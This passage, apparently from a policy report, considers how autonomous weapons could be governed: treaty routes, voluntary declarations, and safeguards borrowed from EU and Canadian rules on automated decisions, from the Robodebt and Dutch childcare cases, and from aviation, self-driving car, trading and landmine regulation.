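States dissatisfied with the CCW's mine rules negotiated a separate ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. The General Assembly is another route. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

A treaty on autonomous weapons made in either way would probably start with the seven countries and many of the campaign's 98. Its drafters could include the ban on targeting people and restore the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. They could also add stronger verification, such as mandatory logs and an investigating body, because they would not need Russia's consent. But they could not count on all 163 votes, because the October resolution asked for negotiations within the CCW and some of its supporters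 would not follow the talks elsewhere.

The states with the largest autonomous weapons programmes would almost certainly stay out of a treaty, and it would not directly restrict Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia. It could also put the states that joined at a disadvantage. 日本時事新聞 argues that if Japan joined and its neighbours did not, Japan's forces would have to follow rules that did not apply to the weapons aimed at them. The size of this disadvantage would depend on what the treaty banned. If it banned only systems that target people, Japan could still defend its ships with automatic guns and attack tanks with autonomous munitions.

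Such a treaty could still have effects beyond its members. Companies in member states make sensors, engines and chips, and a ban on transfers could keep those parts out of prohibited weapons. A member's officers would have to ask what an ally's munitions do before joining that ally on a mission. Widespread practice might eventually help create a customary rule, but a state that objects consistently from the start can usually claim not to be bound by it. These gains would be modest, but they would grow if a large arms exporter joined.

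### Voluntary declarations

Governments can issue a declaration within days of agreeing its wording. The main series of declarations comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use of military AI. The United States also presented its own declaration, based on Pentagon policies. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them.

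This record weakens the usual argument for voluntary texts, which is that they attract states that would refuse a treaty. As the summits' documents became more specific, the most important signatories stopped signing. Nobody verifies compliance, and a new government can easily drop a declaration its predecessor signed. Declarations can still establish habits, such as publishing a policy on human control or telling other armies how a legal review works. The exchanges of national practice that India and the United States want in the GGE would do the same, and they could begin at the March 2027 session without a treaty or even an agreed text.

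## What can be borrowed from the rules on automated official decisions

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons, but many have rules for software used to grade students, refuse benefits or accuse people of fraud. If software rejects a woman's disability claim, she may have a right to learn that a machine was involved, get an explanation, appeal to a human and have mistakes corrected. Some of these safeguards would help against a mistaken strike, but others depend on conditions that rarely exist in war.

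### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, including a way for the person to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

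An organisation could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made this harder. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, the agency described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

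The court held that such a score is a decision if it plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on that finding. A score that lenders often overrule might not count as a decision. The court worried that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22. Under that reading, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

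The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft by the member states dropped the change. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027. The existing article applies until the states and Parliament agree.

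### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses benefit claims or ranks job applicants. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it in any case and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

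This is more specific than anything states have agreed for weapons. But even if a maker supplied a clear manual and a stop button, an agency could still give its staff only 20 seconds per case, and Green's criticism of nominal oversight would then apply.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to the explanatory recital on law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. The rule does not apply to police, border or asylum work if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a government can remove the second check where a false match may lead to an arrest.

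A second person who checks a decision also needs new evidence. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software matched a blurred security image to his driving licence photograph. A second person had picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen only the security video, not the theft. The police held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people on the basis of a face match alone.

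The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems in use before those dates and intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

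### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires stronger safeguards for decisions that could do more harm. A federal department must complete an impact assessment before it puts a system into production, publish the results, and update them when the system's functions or scope change. The directive also covers partly automated decisions, so a department cannot avoid these requirements by adding an official at the final step.

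The assessment is a scored questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described decisions at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and those at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two.

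A weapon that kills would presumably reach the top level, so this scale would forbid the loitering munition from choosing its own target. But the Canadian Armed Forces are exempt because they are not a "department" under the relevant statute, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Department of National Defence is covered, so a system for its paperwork may need a published assessment, while one that selects targets for the forces does not.

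### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to accuse people of receiving too much in benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having earned A$500 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, when she had earned nothing. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old.

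Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves. The automated scheme could start that many cases in a week. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, told reporters that the benefits agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The scheme was linked to a number of suicides, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

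People could appeal, and some won. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, but kept using the method on everyone else. It did not concede in court until November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

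Far fewer people were held personally responsible for it. A royal commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body, including Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two officials among the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department while it prepared the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions to it are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

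Both findings concern officials who misled other officials. Nobody was convicted of sending out hundreds of thousands of false debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for investigation. Officials still reviewed the riskiest claims, whereas Robodebt had removed the official who used to check each case. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the Dutch model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the reviewing officials received no information about why a claim had a high score. They were in much the same position as an operator who sees only a name and a number on a target list.

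Parents who had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature, often had to repay a whole year's benefit or more, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The algorithm was only part of the cause, because officials also pursued suspected fraud aggressively and read the law as requiring full repayment. The parents had an independent forum in the courts, but the country's highest administrative court upheld this harsh reading for years and changed its position only in October 2019.

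Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but he remained prime minister after the election two months later. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Dutch privacy regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and later €3.7 million for an illegal fraud blacklist, but those fines only moved public money from one part of the state to another. More usefully for the parents, the government offered each victim at least €30,000 without first working out the exact loss.

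### Whether people are owed a human decision

People often cite these scandals as reasons for a right to a human decision. A human can notice a fact that the form has no place for, such as the month when the student lost her job. The person affected can also try to persuade a human, who owes her reasons. In 2019 the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson added the democratic argument that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way, and a machine cannot be. This resembles Skerker and colleagues' claim that soldiers give up their protection only to other humans, who run the same risk.

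In 2020 Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, criticised the proposed right to a human decision because human officials are also biased and inconsistent, and nobody can inspect their minds to find out why they refused a claim. The right might therefore give people worse decisions. Huq thought people would do better with a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, from a system properly tested for accuracy and fairness.

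Robodebt does not refute his argument, because the scheme's averaging would have failed any serious test. The Dutch case supports it, since a human reviewed the riskiest claims. But his proposal depends on someone being able to check the model's calibration. Claimants cannot do this themselves the way they can ask to speak to an official, because it would mean testing the model on a hundred thousand other people's files.

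Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and officials would wrongly refuse 100 of them while software would wrongly refuse only 50. On these invented figures, Huq is right to prefer the software. If all 50 appeal to an official who decides each case afresh with the same 10 percent error rate, only 5 remain without their money. A machine decision followed by a human appeal is much better for them than either alone, although appeals take longer and officials may also approve people who are not entitled. But a person cannot appeal after a munition has hit them, so the choice for a strike is between the human and software error rates, and no armed force has published the figures needed to compare them.

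### Why armies are exempt

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The official reason is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for defence (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). The EU's founding treaties also leave national security to member states. The GDPR has a similar limit.

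Because of the word "exclusively", a police force that bought an army's image-recognition software would have to follow the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which is not.

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defence, as does the organisation's founding statute of 1949. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law.

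Some exemption makes practical sense, because a duty to let a person override the system in any particular situation would be hard to meet with a gun that has seconds to stop a missile. But international humanitarian law does not replace every safeguard lost through exemption. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, whereas states removed traceability from their text on weapons in September 2026. The exclusions determine which law applies, but an army can still copy a method that works.

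### From a refused claim to a strike

Notice, explanation, appeal and correction assume a known person, time before the decision takes effect, harm that someone can reverse, and an independent forum. The grading of England's school exams in 2020 met all of these conditions. After the exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government restored the teachers' grades. The table shows how far the same conditions hold when the state uses force.

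| Assumption | Strike by a munition that searches for its target | Targeting list compiled over weeks | Police use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known person | Usually no; it looks for a type of object | Often yes, though not everyone nearby | Usually someone an officer can see and speak to |
| Time before the effect | Only before launch | Days or weeks | Minutes in a siege, almost none in a sudden attack |
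| Reversible harm | No, if it kills | Yes until the attack | Yes for most arrests, no for a fatal shot |
| Independent forum | None beforehand, rarely one afterwards | Possible inside the army, rarely outside it | Often courts and independent investigators, but afterwards |

The loitering munition fails almost every test. The people on the bus could not have received notice, because nobody knew it would target them. IHL requires an effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. Such a warning might persuade people to stay off a road, but it does not give them a chance to contest the identification of their bus as an army truck.

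*A targeting list* is much closer to a benefits file, because there is time to check an entry, and deleting a mistaken one before the attack prevents the harm completely. But the army cannot notify the people listed, since a real enemy commander would then escape, so someone listed by mistake never gets the chance to correct it. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, came to believe he was on a United States kill list after surviving several air strikes. He sued in 2017. A judge at first let the case continue because he was an American citizen with a right to due process, but dismissed it in 2019 after the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court ruled against him in 2021 because it found his account of who had attacked him too speculative.

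An army could have a lawyer with security clearance argue against each entry on a target list, much as British courts use special advocates when a person is not allowed to see the evidence against him. The lawyer would need access to fresh evidence and the power to stop an attack. She should also be able to have a faulty method withdrawn, because Robodebt continued for more than two years after individual claimants had begun to win their cases. The same process would suit buildings. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A similar duty for target databases might have led someone to correct the entry for the school in Minab.

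Police work fits better still, because officers can often give a warning and courts can examine what they did. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a British operation in Gibraltar in which soldiers had shot dead three members of the IRA, an armed Irish republican group. The soldiers had been wrongly told that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control. The court found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life. It blamed the way the authorities had planned and controlled the operation, including their failure to allow for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, but not the soldiers, who honestly believed what they had been told. An investigator could examine a strike in the same way, starting with whoever supplied the classification.

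### What armies could copy

*Impact assessment* does not require a known victim and takes place before anyone is in danger. Many armies already conduct legal reviews of weapons, but Canada's system also requires the results to be published, imposes stricter duties when a decision is harder to reverse, and covers software that only assists a decision. An army could publish which uses it had assessed and what limits it had imposed, without revealing error rates that an enemy could exploit.

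*Records* are also practical. A munition cannot explain its decisions, but it can transmit or store its images, scores and settings. A recorder on board might not survive the explosion, so the army should also keep the mission limits and each reviewer's decision somewhere safer. Australia could refund people partly because it knew whom it had charged and how much, whereas a state without comparable records may not know whom it has killed in an air strike.

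The *SCHUFA test* would address the main weakness of the GGE's characterisation, which is that it leaves out systems that only recommend targets. By the European court's reasoning, a reviewer who accepts almost everything the machine proposes has not really determined the target. An army could check for this by planting false targets among the real ones and comparing how often reviewers approve each kind. The approval rate alone would be a poor measure, since careful reviewers should approve nearly every recommendation from software that is nearly always right. If reviewers approve 97 percent of the real targets and 90 percent of the false ones, they hardly distinguish between the two, and the army should treat the software as the decision-maker and apply the same limits on area, duration and targets as it would to an autonomous weapon. States have not accepted this reading, but an army could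 adopt it as an internal rule.

*Review and compensation afterwards* would have to replace the appeal. An investigator independent of the unit should be able to suspend the software everywhere it is used, because every copy may have the same defect. Under the wider version of Crootof's war torts, families would not have to prove fault. A state could also pay them quickly by following the example of the Dutch government's flat payment, with a fixed sum first and the full loss assessed later.

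## What can be borrowed from aircraft, self-driving cars, trading systems and landmines

Once a munition is diving, it is too late to appeal against the decision to strike. Autopilots, self-driving cars, trading programs and landmines also act before a person could check what they are about to do. The rules for these machines mostly cover testing them and limiting what they can do beforehand, or finding out why they failed afterwards.

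### Aircraft

An aviation authority must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under American and European rules, any failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could never show this. By the reasoning that gave 3,000 trials for an error rate of one in 1,000, they would have to total about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight with one aircraft.

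Engineers instead analyse how each part can fail, and add backups. If three flight computers each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and fail independently, all three will fail together about once in a billion hours. Three copies of one classifier would not give this protection, because they would all mistake the same bus for a truck. Aviation authorities also expect engineers to trace safety-critical code back to written requirements. Nobody can do this for the internal features a neural network uses to tell a truck from a bus.

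Once an aircraft is in service, airlines and crews must report certain incidents even if nobody was hurt. Confidential schemes also collect reports of mistakes that people might otherwise hide. NASA has run one in the United States since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. Under Annex 13 to the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, accident investigators aim only to prevent future accidents and leave blame to other proceedings, because witnesses who fear prosecution tell investigators less.

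Flying has become much safer under these rules. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines and navigation account for some of the fall, so the figures do not measure how much the rules contributed.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that aircraft certification depends on regulators understanding what they approve. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. It made this software more powerful during development, and American regulators, who had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees, did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Authorities around the world grounded the fleet within days of the second crash.

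Armed forces already use some of these methods for their own aircraft. After a serious crash, the US Air Force holds a safety investigation that promises witnesses confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation whose report it can publish. Britain created a Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after a surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, and an inquiry found that the defence ministry and its contractors had neglected safety. But air forces investigate these crashes to protect their own crews, and have less reason to be as thorough when their weapons kill foreign civilians.

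### Self-driving cars

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

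The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She does not fully fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked, but she was the only person convicted.

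A later case involved the manufacturer as well as the driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver. He bent to look for a dropped phone and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

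In August 2025 a jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and the rest to Tesla. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The company had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. In a brief supporting Tesla, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, argues that the punitive award is unlawful because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla had warned drivers, and the jury blamed McGee most. It adds that such awards discourage companies from developing safety technology. The brief challenges only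 the punitive damages, so Tesla could still owe the compensation even if the court accepted every argument.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court held that a jury could find the design defective because drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work. Weapons could likewise be designed not to launch outside their operational design domain, the engineering term for the conditions a system can handle. For example, a munition that confuses buses with trucks at dusk could have a lock that prevents a launch at dusk. The officer who never read the testers' warning would then have had to override the lock to launch, and the override would be on record.

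Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible instead, and regulators can penalise it or suspend its authorisation. Hiding or misstating safety information can be a crime. The user loses her immunity if the car signals her to take over and the time allowed runs out, or if she has tampered with the car to use the feature outside its authorised conditions.

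The UK government must set its safety standard for self-driving cars by comparison with careful and competent human drivers. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation published in June, notes that this is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Claims that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers are similarly ambiguous, because a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than exhausted soldiers may still make more than a rested soldier with a clear view.

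The evidence for self-driving cars is better than for any autonomous weapon. The consultation cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, an American operator, that found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury. Both studies relied on Waymo's data, and the government cautions that other companies' cars may perform differently.

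The transfer of liability has not yet taken effect. The UK government plans to implement the Act fully in 2027 (*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*). Rules against marketing driver assistance as self-driving begin on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). A permit scheme for driverless passenger services has been open since May 2026, but Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed its first stage by September. The Uber and Wayve service that began there that month uses ordinary private-hire licences, so a human driver remains legally responsible while the software drives.

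An army could copy this division of responsibility. A named office in the defence ministry would answer for how the munition behaves within its authorised conditions, and the officer who launched it would answer for using it outside them. However, the British scheme works only if somebody can penalise the company. If the ministry's office faced no penalty, the officer's immunity would leave nobody liable for what the munition did within those conditions.

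### Trading systems

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American markets regulator, traces the loss to a technician who failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, and on the eighth server the setting still activated that function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that stopped the function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards. It therefore kept buying and selling, and turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

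Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, the firm's system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. Trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, enough that the account would have passed its limit within the first second if they had built up at a steady rate.

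An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds price or size limits, appears to be a duplicate, or would take the firm past a preset financial threshold. Knight had not connected its limits to the software that sent the orders, and paid a $12 million penalty. Since 2018, European Union rules have also required firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once.

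One episode offers some evidence that automatic limits work. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. An exchange's software paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, which no human supervisor could have done in time. Regulators found that prices steadied when trading resumed.

With limits of this kind, people decide in advance how much the machine may do and a simpler program enforces the decision, so nobody has to approve each trade. The program only has to check whether the total is too large, not whether a trade is wise. Similarly, a timer can end a munition's search after twenty minutes without recognising any vehicles. The table compares the limits.

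| Trading control | Closest limit on a weapon | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted markets | Area | An enemy can jam or falsify the satellite signal that tells a munition where it is |
| Expiry time on an order | Time | A bus can appear before the time runs out |
| Cap on total orders or losses | Number of attacks | One attack may kill nobody or fifty people |
| Kill switch | Recall | It needs a working radio link |

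A limit caps the damage but does not make each action correct. Knight could still have made $2 million of bad trades.

Limits on each weapon are also not enough. Knight's losses accumulated over millions of orders, and the hundred munitions with a shared flaw could all strike the wrong vehicle even if each were limited to one attack. If the army launches them in groups of five and checks the results before launching the next group, the flaw causes five wrongful strikes instead of a hundred. This works only if someone can see what the first group hit, and it gives the enemy more time to react.

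The SEC found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Armies could adopt that check for munition software without a new law. But Knight bore most of its own loss and survived only because investors rescued it. An army that launches a faulty munition does not bear the harm to people on a foreign road, so it has a weaker incentive to adopt such safeguards.

### Landmines

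A landmine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, so the rules for mines limit how long they remain dangerous and who can reach them. Amended Protocol II, the CCW's 1996 agreement on mines, requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days.

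Anti-personnel mines without these features must be inside a marked area monitored by soldiers and protected by a fence or similar barrier. Armies must also record where they lay mines so that someone can remove them later. Unlike the GGE's text on autonomous weapons, the protocol sets a maximum duration and a failure rate that engineers can test.

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 goes further and outlaws producing, using, storing and transferring victim-activated anti-personnel mines (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It does not ban mines designed for vehicles, or devices that a soldier sets off by command. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

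Landmine Monitor, a research project of the campaign against mines, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine in 2013. These counts include other leftover explosives and miss many victims. By 2024 the average had risen to 17 a day, according to Common Dreams (2025). Civilians made up 90 percent of the victims and children almost half, UN News (2025) reports. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) attributes the increase to fighting in two countries that never joined the treaty, so the rise does not show that the ban failed among its members. Mine clearance and the end of some wars, as well as the ban, contributed to the earlier fall.

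Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, and Finland's and Poland's in early 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine has tried to suspend the treaty during its war, a step that Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) describes as unlawful.

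The five governments argue that Russia, which is not a party and has used mines extensively in Ukraine, now threatens them too. Mines are a cheap way for a small army to slow an invasion. Human Rights Watch objected, in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), that leaving unnecessarily puts civilians at risk. The five states remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so they must still follow its rules on self-destruction, marking and records. This suggests a reason to want modest rules as well as a ban. If states made a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW and some later left it, a CCW protocol would still bind any of them that had joined it.

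### Where weapons differ

Waymo's record last year is a fair guide to next year because pedestrians do not disguise themselves to fool its cars, whereas a munition's test results may be out of date once the enemy changes its camouflage. Traders also try to deceive one another's programs, for instance by placing orders they intend to cancel. Regulators can prosecute traders for this, but camouflage is a lawful tactic in war.

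Secrecy limits how widely armies can share lessons from weapon failures. When a faulty sensor contributes to a plane crash, investigators tell every airline. But if an army announced that its munition mistakes a certain netting pattern for empty ground, it would be telling the enemy how to hide. It could still warn its own units and close allies, as long as they did not sell or leak the information.

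Aviation authorities can treat every death as a failure because airliners are meant to carry people safely. A munition is meant to destroy and often to kill, so a count of deaths does not measure its safety. Investigators must first find out who the dead were, sometimes in enemy-held territory. An airline knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, but an army that hits a bus may record it as a destroyed truck, and then nobody reports an incident.

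The people at risk also have less power over the operator. Benavides's family could sue Tesla in the state where she died. State immunity usually prevents the bus passengers' families from suing the attacking state in local courts, and they cannot vote in its elections.

Finally, no outside regulator can ground an army's munitions during a war. A military safety authority could recommend grounding them, but it belongs to the same government that is trying to win. Britain's military aviation authority shows that a ministry can separate safety officials from operational commanders, though it cannot make them independent of the ministry itself.

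### What transfers

Safeguards transfer best when an army can build them into the weapon or its own procedures before a launch, and worst when they rely on outsiders learning what happened or having power over the army.

| Mechanism | How far it transfers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation separate from blame | Whole | Some armed forces already do this for aircraft crashes |
| Second check on software installation | Whole | It needs no outside body and reveals nothing to the enemy |
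| Automatic limits on time and number of attacks | Whole | Simple devices can enforce them without identifying the target |
| Automatic limit on area | In part | An enemy may falsify the weapon's position |
| Certification before use | In part | Tests go out of date as the enemy adapts |
| Mandatory incident reporting | In part | An army may not know it made a mistake, and will share little |
| Responsibility assigned to an authorised body | In part | Somebody must be able to penalise that body |
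| Kill switch | In part | It fails when the radio link does |
| Marking and fencing | In part | They suit a fixed gun or minefield, not a munition sent into enemy territory |
| Treaty ban on a type of weapon | In part | It binds only members, and they can leave |
| Outside regulator that can ground a fleet | Not at all in combat | No such body has authority over a state at war |
| Lawsuits by victims where the harm happened | Hardly at all | State immunity usually blocks them |
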